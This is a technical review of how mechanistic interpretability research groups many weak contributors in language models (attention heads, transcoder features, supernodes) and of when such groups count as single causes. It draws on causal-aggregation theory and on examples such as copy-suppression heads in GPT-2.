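# What Is Hidden When Many Weak Contributors to a Neural Network's Output Are Grouped Together

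## How weak contributors are found and merged into groups

Mechanistic interpretability is AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by studying its internal parts. Much of it concerns large language models, which read a text and give every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a score called a logit, then convert the logits into probabilities. When researchers look for the parts of a model that raised a particular token's logit, they often find dozens or hundreds that each raised or lowered it a little, and seldom find one that accounts for most of the increase. To make the explanation simple enough for a person to follow, they merge these weak contributors into a handful of named groups, such as "Texas" or "say a capital".

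Whether a named group fairly represents its members depends on how researchers measured the contributors and how they chose which ones to group. Both the measurement and the grouping are based on how a language model adds up contributions to produce its answer.

### The running sum

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of the text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new vector and adds it to the one it received, so the state at any depth is the original token vector plus everything the layers have added so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream, and much later work on the inside of language models builds on that description.

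At the end of the stack the model compares the final sum with a fixed set of directions, one for each possible next token. The logit of a token is the dot product of its direction with the final sum, after a rescaling. Since a dot product of a sum is a sum of dot products, the logit splits into one term for each thing that was added. Let e be the original token vector, aᵢ the output of attention head i, mₗ the output of MLP layer l (the next subsection explains both), and u the direction of the token in question. Then

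logit = (u·e + Σ u·aᵢ + Σ u·mₗ) / ρ

where ρ is the overall size of the final sum. Each term, divided by ρ, is the contribution of one component: a signed amount, positive if the component raised the logit and negative if it lowered it.

The divisor ρ depends on all the components, so removing one would rescale the contributions of all the others. For a single run of the model, one can treat ρ as fixed at its value in that run, which makes the split exact. Many accounts, including *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026), leave out the rescaling, so their split is an approximation.

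Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied how Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 36 layers and 32 attention heads per layer, learns a made-up labelling rule from its prompt. The prompt lists twelve sentences, each followed by an invented label such as "foo" or "bar" according to its class (e.g. complaint or compliment), and ends with a new sentence for the model to label. They measured the margin, which is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one, in nats. The average margin was +0.68 nats, so the model favoured the right label by about two to one. Attention in the last six layers contributed +0.66 of this, attention in the nine layers before them contributed +0.14, and the late MLP layers contributed −0.11. The split covered every head and MLP layer, and its total was within 0.05 nats of the model's actual margin on average.

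When Gao and Gao replaced the final sentence with one of the other class, the margin moved by 1.33 nats. No single head directly contributed more than 0.2 nats, so a search for one responsible head would have failed. It took 14 heads to account for half of the direct effect and 46 to account for 80%.

### Heads, neurons, features and transcoders

Two main kinds of component add to the residual stream. One is the attention head, which takes information from the stream at earlier tokens, transforms it, and adds the result at the current token. The head's attention pattern is how strongly it draws on each earlier token. Elhage and colleagues showed that this pattern, which determines where the information comes from, is separate from the transformation, which determines what the head copies. They also showed that the heads in one layer work independently and that their outputs add up, so a researcher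 can attribute a separate contribution to each head.

An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer works on one position at a time. It has thousands of neurons. Each computes a single number, its activation, and adds a fixed vector scaled by that number. Neurons are awkward units for explaining a model because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual explanation that a model has to represent many more concepts than it has neurons.

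For this reason many researchers work with features. To obtain them they train a second, auxiliary network on the model's internal activity. This network, a sparse dictionary, takes in a vector h from inside the model and computes a much longer vector

z = f(W h + b)

in which W and b are learned and f keeps every entry at zero or above. From z it then tries to reconstruct a target vector, also taken from inside the model. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and keeps the number of non-zero entries small. Each entry of z is a feature. According to Hanna and colleagues, z often has 32 times as many entries as h or more, but only a few of them are active at once. Researchers work out what a feature responds to by reading the passages on which it is most active and by checking which next tokens it makes more or less likely.

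A transcoder is a sparse dictionary that predicts an MLP layer's output from its input, so that it can replace the layer in an analysis. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature takes its input at one layer and adds to the predicted output of that MLP layer and every later one. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced all the MLP layers of an 18-layer Anthropic research model with a cross-layer transcoder, and the result chose the same next token as the original on only half of a varied set of prompts. To study a particular prompt, they therefore add the reconstruction errors back in as fixed terms, which makes the totals match the original model's but leaves part of the computation unexplained.

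### Three measurements

Direct logit attribution measures a contribution with the least computation. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) defines it as projecting a component's output onto the direction of the target token, which gives the split that the formula above describes. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) applies the method to single heads and neurons, not just whole layers, and divides each head's contribution according to which earlier tokens the head drew on. Direct logit attribution counts only what a component adds directly to the output, so a head whose output matters because a later head uses it will get a small score or none.

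Ablation measures a component's whole effect, whatever path that effect takes. The researcher removes the component's output, by setting it to zero or replacing it with its average over many prompts, then runs the model again and records how the answer changes. Gao and Gao used the average. Their model has about ninety heads that they call readers, which attend from the end of the prompt to the labels of matching examples and copy those labels forward. Removing twenty readers together lowered the margin by 0.74 nats, while removing twenty random heads from the same layers changed it by 0.02. Removing any single reader lowered it by at most 0.09. Yet by direct attribution, the readers' attention layers had contributed only +0.14 nats, because the readers mostly gather information that heads in the last layers turn into logits. A group that looks negligible by one of these measurements may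 therefore be essential by the other.

Ablation is also slow, because the model has to be run separately for each component. Steering, a related intervention, changes an activation without removing it, for instance by doubling it or reversing its sign.

The third measurement produces a graph. An attribution graph covers one prompt and one predicted token. Its nodes are the features active on that prompt, the input tokens, the reconstruction errors and the candidate output tokens, and its edges are estimated direct effects of one node on another. Ameisen and colleagues define the weight of the edge from a source feature s to a target t as

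A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activation of the source on this prompt and w(s→t) is the weight that connects the two. A source with activation 3 and a weight of 0.5 to its target has an edge of +1.5, and with a weight of −0.5 it has an edge of −1.5 and inhibits the target. The weight adds up all the linear paths between the two nodes, both straight along the residual stream and through attention heads. Effects that pass through another feature on the way do not count towards this edge, because they appear in the graph as a chain of several edges.

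This requires the attention patterns and rescaling factors to stay frozen at the values they had on the prompt. The rest is then linear, so a feature's incoming edges add up to the total input that determines whether it becomes active. Each edge therefore measures a contribution to a feature, just as direct logit attribution measures a contribution to an output.

Freezing the attention patterns leaves part of the computation unexplained. Ameisen and colleagues describe a prompt that mentions an Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt". The graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, links the earlier "Sally" to the prediction "Sally" but omits the interesting part, which is why the attention heads attended to that word. Each graph also covers only a single prompt. In a 2025 review of the method by researchers from five organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compare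 attribution graphs to execution traces, because a graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39 without showing how it adds numbers in general.

### Why researchers make groups

Even after automatic pruning removes the less influential parts, an attribution graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, too many for a person to take in without grouping them. Grouping also helps because features are often narrower than the concept a researcher has in mind. In larger dictionaries, a broad feature tends to break up into several specific ones that hardly overlap, an effect called feature splitting (*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, 2026). Ameisen and colleagues ran into it when they wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during". They looked for a feature active on all twelve, as a true "say during" feature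 would be, but each candidate was active on only some of them. They conclude that a single feature is often best understood as a partial contributor to some larger piece of the mechanism.

Researchers handle many weak contributors by grouping nodes in an attribution graph into a supernode, which they draw, label and often intervene on as one node. Each member is a feature paired with a position in the text, so the same feature at two positions makes two nodes.

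In the example that introduces the idea, the 18-layer model is given the name of a fictional organisation, "The National Digital Analytics Group", followed by "(N", and completes the acronym with "DAG". Three features are active on the word "Digital". Each responds to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts, so on other texts they would not always be active together. For the acronym, all that matters is that the word begins with a D, and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes. Merging them into one box labelled "Digital" therefore loses nothing that the explanation needs. In the finished diagram, this box leads to another labelled "say D_", which stands for features that promote D as the first letter of the completion. "Analytics" and "Group" lead to similar boxes for the second and third letters, and the paths meet in features that promote "DAG".

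Ameisen and colleagues tested the diagram by steering, which meant reversing the sign of every feature in a supernode and recording the effects downstream. Reversing the features of one word suppressed the features for the matching letter, and the supernode "say DA_" responded to both "Digital" and "Analytics", as the diagram predicts. This is good evidence for the supernodes and the arrows between them, but weaker evidence about any single feature, because all the features in a supernode were changed together. The supernode "say D_" contains six features, while "say _A" contains only one. Reversing "say _A" barely changed the answer, and the effect became visible only at minus five times its original value. The researchers attribute this partly to the supernode having a single feature and partly to its indirect route to the output.

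### How people choose the members

The "Digital" features are easy to group because they agree in every respect that matters for the prompt. For the general case, Ameisen and colleagues offer guidelines that leave room for judgement. Depending on the claim the diagram is meant to illustrate, they group features that are active in similar contexts, features that have similar links to the input tokens or similar effects on the logits, or features with similar incoming or outgoing edges. They also prefer that the members of a supernode generally promote one another and that their effects on later nodes have the same sign.

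The second preference matters most for what a group can conceal. If all members push a given later node in the same direction, large effects on that node cannot cancel out in the group's total. But this is only a preference, and *Circuit Tracing* does not report how often the published supernodes meet it. The paper acknowledges that it does not try to quantify how coherent its groups are, and leaves readers to judge. It also reports that none of the automated clustering methods tried covered all the groupings needed.

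Some of their groups are much looser than "Digital". To explain how the model completes a sentence about Michael Jordan with "basketball", they put into one supernode features that respond to the name "Michael", to the full name, to other celebrities, and to Michael Jordan along with unrelated things. One member responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to the player. They accept such features as long as the features share some facet relevant to the prompt. This is reasonable for explaining one sentence, but it means that the label describes the role the researcher assigned to the group and may describe individual members badly.

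Once the groups exist, the diagram replaces all the edges between two of them, possibly dozens, with a single arrow that carries one number. *Circuit Tracing* calculates this number by adding up the edges from every member of the source group and then taking a weighted average over the members of the target group.

Finding and grouping contributors is slow and takes trial and error. A LessWrong post, *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, describes how researchers start from the predicted token, find the nodes that influence it most, read the passages on which those nodes are most active, group the nodes that seem to play similar parts, and revise. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, report that a full graph takes a researcher one to two hours. They also examined fifteen hand-annotated graphs for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. The average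 graph had 6.6 groups of about 4.9 features each, and about 34 grouped features in total. A typical group is therefore small enough for someone to inspect every member, although published figures usually show only the labels.

### Other kinds of group

Supernodes are specific to attribution graphs, but researchers form similar groups wherever they face many weak contributors. Those who study attention heads, for example, sort them by function. Besides "readers", Gao and Gao identify about twenty "writers" that attach the class of each example sentence to its label, "copiers" in the last six layers that turn the collected labels into logits, and about two dozen "brakes" that work against the most recent label. They describe the larger groups as populations because no single head in them is indispensable.

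The term "feature family" has more than one meaning in research on sparse dictionaries. In *A Geometric View*, a family is a set of units that tend to be active together. In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), it is a general parent feature with more specific child features, linked by how often they occur together. Both definitions group features by when they are active, but features that are active at the same time can still have quite different effects.

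An algorithm can also group contributors into clusters by measured similarity. For example, *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) clusters neurons by the inputs that drive them and the outputs they change.

All these groups replace a list of members with one label and often one number. Ameisen and colleagues themselves think that grouping by hand probably loses information. The members may push the output in opposite directions, so a modest total can hide large effects that nearly cancel. They may act on the output through different later components, so what looks like one cause is several mechanisms. Some may matter only on certain prompts, so the members responsible for the group's effect can change from one prompt to the next while the label stays the same.

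## When a group of contributors can be treated as one cause

Readers of a grouped diagram usually take an arrow from a supernode to mean that more of the group produces more of whatever the arrow points to. This is correct only if it doesn't matter which members supply the increase. The same problem arises in other fields with totals such as national income or years of schooling, and economists have written about it since at least the 1950s. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists have worked out fairly exactly when a total can count as a cause.

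### Total cholesterol

Spirtes and Scheines (2004), in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, imagine researchers who conclude from observation that high cholesterol causes heart disease and therefore recommend diets that lower it. Unknown to them, total cholesterol is the sum of LDL cholesterol, which causes heart disease, and HDL cholesterol, which prevents it. The recommended diets change LDL and HDL in proportions that differ from diet to diet, so experiments with the diets give very different results.

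The example comes with invented probabilities:

| HDL | LDL | Total | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 |

A doctor who sets a patient's total to "medium" may produce a risk of 0.1 or 0.8. With the frequencies that Spirtes and Scheines assume for the two substances, the average risk in the population is about 0.48, so the same change to the total can protect or harm the patient. They call such a manipulation ambiguous because the value of the total does not determine the values of the actual causes.

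Spirtes and Scheines think that someone asked for the effect of a medium total can honestly give the whole range of possible values, average over it with stated prior probabilities, or reply "can't tell". Giving just one of the values is misleading unless one adds that there are others. A randomised trial would produce a single value without that caveat, because nothing in its results would show that they depended on how the experimenters had changed the total. The same is true of an ablation or steering experiment on a group of features, which measures the effect of one particular way of changing the group, however carefully it is run.

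The story has some basis in history. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) recounts that experimenters once assigned patients to diets to raise or lower their total cholesterol, and that some found higher total cholesterol increased heart disease while others found the opposite.

In a second version of the example, the risk of heart disease depends only on the total, and is 0.1 if the total is low, 0.3 if it is medium and 0.8 if it is high. Setting the total to medium now has a definite effect on heart disease, whichever substance supplies it. But setting the total to medium still has no definite effect on another disease in the example, whose risk is 0.2 when HDL is low and 0.9 when HDL is high. Whether a total is a proper cause or an ambiguous one can therefore depend on which effect is being considered.

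### The equal-effects condition

When effects add up, as they do for the direct edges into a node of an attribution graph, the general rule follows from a few lines of algebra.

Let a group have members with activations x₁, x₂, …, xₙ. Let S = Σ xᵢ be the group's total, and let

Y = Σ bᵢxᵢ

be the group's effect on some later quantity, such as a logit. The number bᵢ is the amount by which Y changes when member i rises by 1 and the others stay put. Now suppose that S rises by 1. Each member changes by some amount dᵢ, which may be negative, and the dᵢ sum to 1. The change in Y is

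ΔY = Σ bᵢdᵢ

If every bᵢ equals the same number b, then ΔY = b Σ dᵢ = b, whatever the mix of changes. If two members have different effects, ΔY depends on the mix, because a rise entirely from the first member changes Y by b₁ and a rise entirely from the second changes it by b₂. So the total has a single effect on Y if and only if all the bᵢ are equal.

The table shows the calculation for a group with equal effects and for one with unequal effects. Each row gives one way to raise the total by exactly 1.

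| Changes in the three members | ΔY if b = (2, 2, 2) | ΔY if b = (3, 1, −2) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 2 | 3 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 2 | −2 |
| (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) | 2 | ⅔ |
| (2, 0, −1) | 2 | 8 |
| (−1, 0, 2) | 2 | −7 |

For the second group, the effect can be arbitrarily large in either direction, because one member can rise by any amount while another falls to compensate. Y can change even when the total stays the same. For example, raising the first member by 1 and lowering the third by 1 adds 5 to Y. This is why swapping members at a constant total is a useful experiment.

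A group is safer to treat as one cause when all its members push Y in the same direction, but the sign of its effect is guaranteed only if no member falls as the total rises. In that case, raising the total by 1 changes Y by an amount between the smallest bᵢ and the largest. If some members fall while others rise, the sign can be wrong: with b = (3, 1) and changes of (−1, 2), both members promote Y and the total rises by 1, yet Y falls by 1. Ameisen and colleagues prefer supernodes whose members have effects of the same sign, but this prevents reversals only when the members move in the same direction.

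If we add up contributions, bᵢxᵢ, instead of activations, a rise of 1 in the total always raises Y by 1. Tsao, Muandet and colleagues (2026) give a more general rule in *Lost in Aggregation*. A weighted sum, S = Σ αᵢxᵢ, has a single effect on Y whenever each member's effect is proportional to its weight, so that bᵢ = ταᵢ for one number τ. They call this proportional aggregation and remark that it makes the claim about the total close to trivial. The claim is certainly close to trivial for a group's net contribution, which is by definition the amount the group adds to Y. To know what happens when one member doubles, a researcher still needs that member's own bᵢ. Weights chosen for one outcome will also usually be wrong for another.

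### Several later components and several prompts

A contributor in a neural network normally affects many later components, so its effect is a list of numbers, bᵢ = (bᵢ₁, bᵢ₂, …, bᵢₖ), with one entry for each component. The derivation applies to each entry separately, so a simple total can act as one cause of all k components only if every member of the group has the same list.

Suppose that increasing feature A by 1 raises a later component P by 2 and has no effect on another component, Q, while increasing feature B by 1 raises Q by 2 and has no effect on P. P and Q each add their value to the logit of the answer, so both features have the same effect on the logit, and their total predicts it perfectly. But a rise of 1 in the total may raise P by 2 or leave it unchanged, depending on which feature increased. If a researcher removes Q, feature B no longer affects the logit, while feature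 A still does. No choice of weights can make this group act as a single cause, because the features' effects on P and Q, (2, 0) and (0, 2), are not multiples of each other.

The effects can also change with the prompt, which makes them functions bᵢ(p). This is unavoidable in an attribution graph, because the weight connecting two features depends on the attention patterns, which differ between prompts. The group is still a single cause, with a strength that depends on the prompt, if the effects vary in the same way for every member, but not if they vary separately. For example, feature A might have an effect of 2 on geography prompts and 0 on sport prompts, while feature B has the reverse. Over an even mixture of these prompts, each has an average effect of 1, so the averages satisfy the condition exactly, although the two features do not satisfy it on any single prompt.

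Apart from differences in size, the one condition can fail in three ways: members may have effects of opposite sign, they may act through different routes, or their effects may depend differently on the prompt.

Grouping can obscure the direction of an effect as well as its size. *Phenomenological Causality* (Janzing and Garrido Mejia, 2022) describes two averages, one of X₁ and X₂ and the other of Y₁ and Y₂, in a system where X₁ influences Y₁ and Y₂ influences X₂. Someone who can change only X₁ and Y₁ will conclude that the first average influences the second, while someone who can change only X₂ and Y₂ will conclude the reverse. A transformer computes its layers in order, so this confusion cannot arise between two single components in different layers. It can arise between two groups if each has members in both earlier and later layers.

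### Members that move in fixed proportion

There is one important exception to the equal-effects condition. If each member always supplies the same share of the total, so that xᵢ = pᵢS, then

Y = (Σ bᵢpᵢ) S

and the total predicts Y exactly, however different the members' effects are. Take b = (3, 1, −2) again, with shares of 50, 30 and 20 per cent. Each unit of the total then goes with 1.5 + 0.3 − 0.4 = 1.4 units of Y. When the total is 10, the members are at 5, 3 and 2, and Y is 14. As long as the shares hold, nobody watching the system run could tell from S and Y that one of the members works against the other two.

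Removing the third member reveals this immediately. The total falls from 10 to 8, so a researcher relying on the ratio of 1.4 would expect Y to fall to 11.2, but Y rises to 18.

Janzing and Garrido Mejia use temperature as an everyday example. To someone who only observes them, the temperature at a weather sensor and the region's average temperature are nearly the same, so people speak of "the temperature" and ask how today's affects tomorrow's. But warming the air around the sensor would have a negligible effect on tomorrow's temperature, while warming the whole region would have a large one.

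This exception affects how to interpret steering experiments. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of every feature in a supernode, they multiplied all the members by the same factor, which kept their proportions on that prompt unchanged. This can confirm that the group as a whole, in those proportions, has the effect shown in the diagram. A group whose members have effects of (3, 1, −2) could pass this test as easily as one whose members have effects of (2, 2, 2).

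The exception does not require exactly fixed shares. Zhu, Budhathoki and colleagues (2023) show in *Meaningful Causal Aggregation and Paradoxical Confounding* that cause and effect carry over to totals if the person intervening draws the members from the distribution they ordinarily have at the chosen total. They call this a natural macro-intervention. In the cholesterol example, about 73 per cent of the people with a medium total have high LDL and low HDL. A natural intervention that set the total to medium would reproduce this mix and give a definite risk of about 0.61, though this is not the risk of any individual patient. *Formalizing and falsifying causal pathways of rare events* (2026) uses the same method for events such as a variable passing an unusually high threshold. Many values pass the threshold, so the paper defines the intervention as a random draw from the values that the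 variable takes when the event actually occurs.

This method has limits because, as Tsao and colleagues point out, the ordinary distribution may contain no example of the total a researcher wants to set. This is a practical problem for steering. Feature activations are never negative, so a model running normally never produces the negative values that come from reversing a supernode, and the researcher has no natural mix to copy.

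### Studies of aggregated treatments

Two recent works by economists and statisticians examine what standard methods estimate when the supposed cause, which economists call the treatment, is actually a total of several components. *Causal Inference for Aggregated Treatment* (Caetano, Caetano and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of the time children spend on enrichment activities, which combines homework, music lessons and sports. For simplicity, the example assumes that each child either does or does not do each activity, so the total ranges from 0 to 3.

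To estimate the effect of one more activity, an analyst compares children who do two activities with children who do one. Some of these comparisons, such as homework and music against homework alone, are the kind the analyst intends, and Caetano and colleagues call them congruent. Others, such as homework and music against sports alone, are incongruent because at least one activity goes down as the total goes up.

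They prove that the overall difference is a weighted average of these individual comparisons, but the weights are not unique. Suppose the three possible single activities are equally common, and so are the three possible pairs. One valid set of weights gives each of the six congruent comparisons a weight of one sixth and the incongruent ones zero. Another gives each of the three incongruent comparisons a weight of one third and the congruent ones zero. Both produce exactly the same overall difference, so the analyst cannot tell from it alone which description is right.

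Weights can also be negative. The incongruent comparison of homework and music together against sports alone equals the effect of adding music to homework, plus the effect of adding homework to sports, minus the effect of adding sports to homework. If adding sports to homework helps the child, that benefit lowers the total. These problems don't come from faulty data, and they remain even if the experimenter assigns the activities at random.

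In another of their examples, 80 per cent of the children with one activity do homework, and 80 per cent of those with two do music and sports. No set of weights can then avoid incongruent comparisons. Suppose that homework adds 5 points to a child's score, and that music and sports add 1 point each. If the remaining children are spread evenly over the other combinations, as in the example, those with one activity gain 4.2 points on average and those with two gain only 2.8. Doing more activities therefore appears to lower scores, even though each activity raises them.

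The share of possible comparisons that are incongruent grows quickly with the size of the group. By the counting rule of Caetano and colleagues, a group of three on-or-off members allows 15 comparisons between neighbouring totals, of which 3 are incongruent. A group of five, about the size of an average hand-made supernode, allows 210, of which 130 are incongruent. In their data on children's time use, some estimated effects put at least 30 to 40 per cent of their weight on incongruent comparisons. Estimates that left these comparisons out were roughly twice as large.

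This applies most directly to researchers who record a group's total activation over many prompts and relate it to the model's output. They are in the analyst's position, except that they can also see and change every member, which economists often cannot do.

Tsao and colleagues ask the more basic question of what it means to intervene on a total. The experimenter could set every member to a chosen value, overriding its usual causes, or could require only that the members add up to a given total, while they go on responding to those causes. In a language model, the first corresponds to fixing each feature's activation by hand. An extreme form of the second would be to select prompts on which the features happen to add up to the required total. Those prompts will differ in many other ways, and those differences may themselves change the output. Tsao and colleagues therefore adopt the first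 meaning, since under the second a group can appear to have an effect even when none of its members does.

Even the first meaning doesn't specify how a change in the total is divided among the members, and the paper shows how much this matters for a common statistical method. An instrumental variable shifts the treatment and affects the outcome only through it. Economists use one to estimate effects when they cannot run an experiment. In a simulation with two members, the instrument raises both equally, while the policy being evaluated raises the first by 2 for every 1 by which it lowers the second. If the members' effects are 0.5 and 2, the policy lowers the outcome by 1 for each unit increase in the total. The instrumental estimate is +1.25, which is correct for a change that raises both members equally but has the wrong sign for the policy.

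### Consistency between two levels of description

Causal abstraction is the study of when a coarse causal model and a detailed one can both be true of the same system. Rubenstein and colleagues set a strict standard, which they call an exact transformation. It requires one rule that converts each detailed state to a coarse one, for example by adding up the members of each group, and another that matches each detailed intervention with a coarse one. The two models are consistent if we always get the same coarse state when we intervene on the details, let the system run and convert the result as when we make the matching intervention in the coarse model. Total cholesterol fails this test because two diets match the same coarse intervention but lead to different amounts of heart disease.

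For linear systems, Rubenstein and colleagues prove a version of the equal-effects condition in which both cause and effect are groups. Averaging each group gives a consistent coarse model if every member of the first group has the same summed effect on the members of the second. Features A and B from the earlier example meet this requirement, since A adds 2 to P and B adds 2 to Q. An arrow from the pair (A, B) to the pair (P, Q) is therefore sound as long as experimenters always set a whole group at once, which the theorem assumes. If they may also set P on its own, the coarse model no longer gives the right answers, so whether two models are consistent depends on which interventions are allowed.

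Removing members one at a time creates a further difficulty. Suppose a group has two members and the first has a value of 1. Removing the second leaves a total of 1, and then removing the first as well leaves a total of 0. The second step builds on the first in the detailed model, but in the coarse model the two steps contradict each other because they set the same total to different values. Rubenstein and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring that interventions that build on one another in the detailed model also do so in the coarse one.

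Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2016), in *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems*, build the coarse variable by grouping detailed states only if they have the same effects, rather than starting with a group and checking it. In their simulated experiment, they show images of bars to 100 artificial neurons. A horizontal bar makes some of the neurons fire in a joint pulse with probability 0.8, and a vertical bar makes the same neurons fire in a rhythm with probability 0.8. "Contains a horizontal bar" is a proper cause of the pulse because nothing else in the image changes the pulse's probability, but "contains a vertical bar" is not, because the probability of a pulse is then 0.8 if the image also contains a horizontal bar and 0 otherwise.

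They call such a coarse variable a subsidiary cause. It omits some causal information and is valid only for the effect it is paired with. They also show that almost no possible system has any subsidiary causes, so finding one is good evidence of a separate mechanism. Similarly, in the linear case, a network with arbitrary weights would almost never give two features exactly the same effect, so the claim that training has produced a group that behaves as a unit needs its own evidence.

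### Approximate and purpose-relative groups

Few real groups could meet a standard of exact equality, and critics of the standard argue that few need to. Rubenstein and colleagues themselves suggest relaxing it, since a slightly inaccurate model with few variables may be more useful than an accurate one with many. In the linear case, the loss of accuracy depends on how the members change. Suppose their effects on Y are 2.2, 2.0 and 1.8. If the total rises by 1 and no member falls, Y rises by between 1.8 and 2.2, so it is reasonable to call the effect "about 2". The error can be larger if some members rise while others fall. Raising the first by 3 and lowering the third by 2 also raises the total by 1, but it raises Y by 3.

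Making "approximately" precise requires measuring the error, and *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) describes a way to do this by sampling. The experimenter picks a value for the coarse variable, draws a detailed setting compatible with it, runs both models and compares the resulting distributions. The error of the abstraction is the average mismatch over many draws.

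The measured error depends on how the experimenter draws the detailed settings. For the group with effects of (3, 1, −2) and shares of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, an experimenter who always keeps those shares will find no error, while one who draws freely from every compatible setting will find a very large one. Zhu and colleagues raise this objection to approximate abstraction in general, because someone has to choose the weights on the detailed interventions and researchers are unlikely to agree on them. An error figure for a supernode is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher also reports which mixes of members were used to calculate it.

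A different reply is that a group only has to serve the purpose it was made for. The second cholesterol example and the subsidiary causes of Chalupka and colleagues support this. In both, a coarse variable is a proper cause of one effect and an ambiguous cause of another. The three "Digital" features in the acronym example are a good practical case, because the diagram only has to explain why the model wrote a D on that one prompt.

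This seems a sound defence of that group, as long as the claim is no broader than the purpose requires. The features all have positive edges to the same later nodes, so they agree in sign and in their immediate targets, but their effects may differ in size. Predicting what happens when a single "Digital" feature is missing, or when the word appears in a different kind of sentence, requires knowing the features' separate effects.

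## Members of a group that push in opposite directions

A group whose members push the output in opposite directions can look minor from its total alone. Anyone with the members' separate contributions can check for this using a short calculation.

### Net and gross contribution

Suppose the members of a group contribute c₁, c₂, …, cₙ to a chosen quantity, such as a logit. The net contribution is their ordinary sum, N = Σ cᵢ. The gross contribution is the sum of their sizes regardless of sign, G = Σ |cᵢ|. The cancelled share is the part of the gross that does not survive in the net:

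cancelled share = 1 − |N| / G

Five features might contribute +3, +2, +1, −2 and −3. The net is 1 and the gross is 11, so the cancelled share is 1 − 1/11, or 0.91. A grouped diagram would show one weak arrow of +1, but removing the last feature would raise the total to 4, and removing the first would lower it to −2.

The cancelled share also equals 2 × min(P, M) / (P + M), where P is the sum of the positive contributions and M is the combined size of the negative ones. In the example, P is 6 and M is 5, which gives 10/11 again. The share is 0 when all the members have the same sign and 1 when P equals M.

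The cancelled share depends on how finely the researcher divides the network. In Gao and Gao's labelling task, two blocks of attention layers contributed +0.66 and +0.14 nats to the margin and the late MLP layers contributed −0.11, so the cancelled share among these three terms is 0.24. But each term is a total over many components, and the attention layers include the "brakes" that work against the most recent label. Dividing these totals into their components leaves the net unchanged and cannot reduce the gross, so the share among individual components must be at least 0.24 and may be much higher.

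Unrelated contributions also cancel, so a high cancelled share is not remarkable on its own. If n contributions are independent and normally distributed around zero with the same spread, the ratio |N| / G is typically around 1/√n. A hundred random contributions would therefore have a cancelled share of about 0.9, much like the five features above. The share also ignores scale, since contributions of +0.003 and −0.003 cancel completely even though both are too small to matter. It is best to report the share with the gross, and to look for separate evidence that the opposition is consistent.

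### Heads that lower the right answer

The best-known early case comes from GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how it completes sentences that mention one name once and another name twice. The task, called indirect object identification, is to supply the name that occurs only once. In one example, Mary and John have gone to a shop, and the text breaks off after "John gave a drink to", so the right answer is "Mary". They measured performance by subtracting the logit of the repeated name from the logit of the right one, and the difference averaged 3.56.

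Wang and colleagues explained the behaviour with a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes. To find the heads that act directly on the output, they replaced each head's direct contribution with the one it makes when the sentence contains three unrelated names. Replacing any of three heads, which they called name movers, sharply lowered the logit difference. These heads attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output. Replacing head 10.7 (layer 10, head 7) or head 11.10 raised the difference. These two heads also attend to "Mary", but they lower the logit of whatever name they attend to, so they were called negative name movers. Wang and colleagues speculated that these heads help the model hedge, which would limit the penalty for confident mistakes.

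Their measurements also show that a researcher could easily underrate the pair by removing only one head at a time. With only the circuit's heads active, the logit difference was about 3.10. Removing head 10.7 raised it by 0.17, to 3.27, and removing head 11.10 raised it by 0.03, to 3.13. Removing both raised it by 0.97, to 4.07.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) later explained this pattern in *Copy Suppression*. They examined head 10.7 on ordinary web text and found that it mainly suppresses predictions of words that have already appeared, whether or not they are names. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love" because the word has already occurred. Head 10.7 detects that prediction, attends back to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. The head lowers the logit of "Mary" in the same way, since "Mary" also appeared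 earlier and other heads strongly predict it. Once one such head has lowered a word's logit, the next has less to suppress, so when head 10.7 is missing, head 11.10 suppresses more and makes up for much of the loss.

To measure how much of the head's behaviour is copy suppression, McDougall and colleagues removed everything else the head does. They restricted it to the 5 per cent of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and allowed it only to lower the model's prediction of each one. They then compared the model's output probabilities with the originals. The difference was 23.1 per cent as large as when they replaced the head's output with its average, so they attribute 76.9 per cent of the head's effect to copy suppression.

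### Writers and cancellers

Head 10.7 and the name movers have opposite effects, but Wang and colleagues put them in separate classes from the start. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Han-yu Wang (2026) found heads with opposite effects within a group that researchers usually treat as one. A function vector is the sum of selected attention heads' average outputs on a task. Inserting the vector for antonyms into an unrelated prompt can make a model produce an antonym, so it is natural to assume that the heads behind the vector are the ones that do the task.

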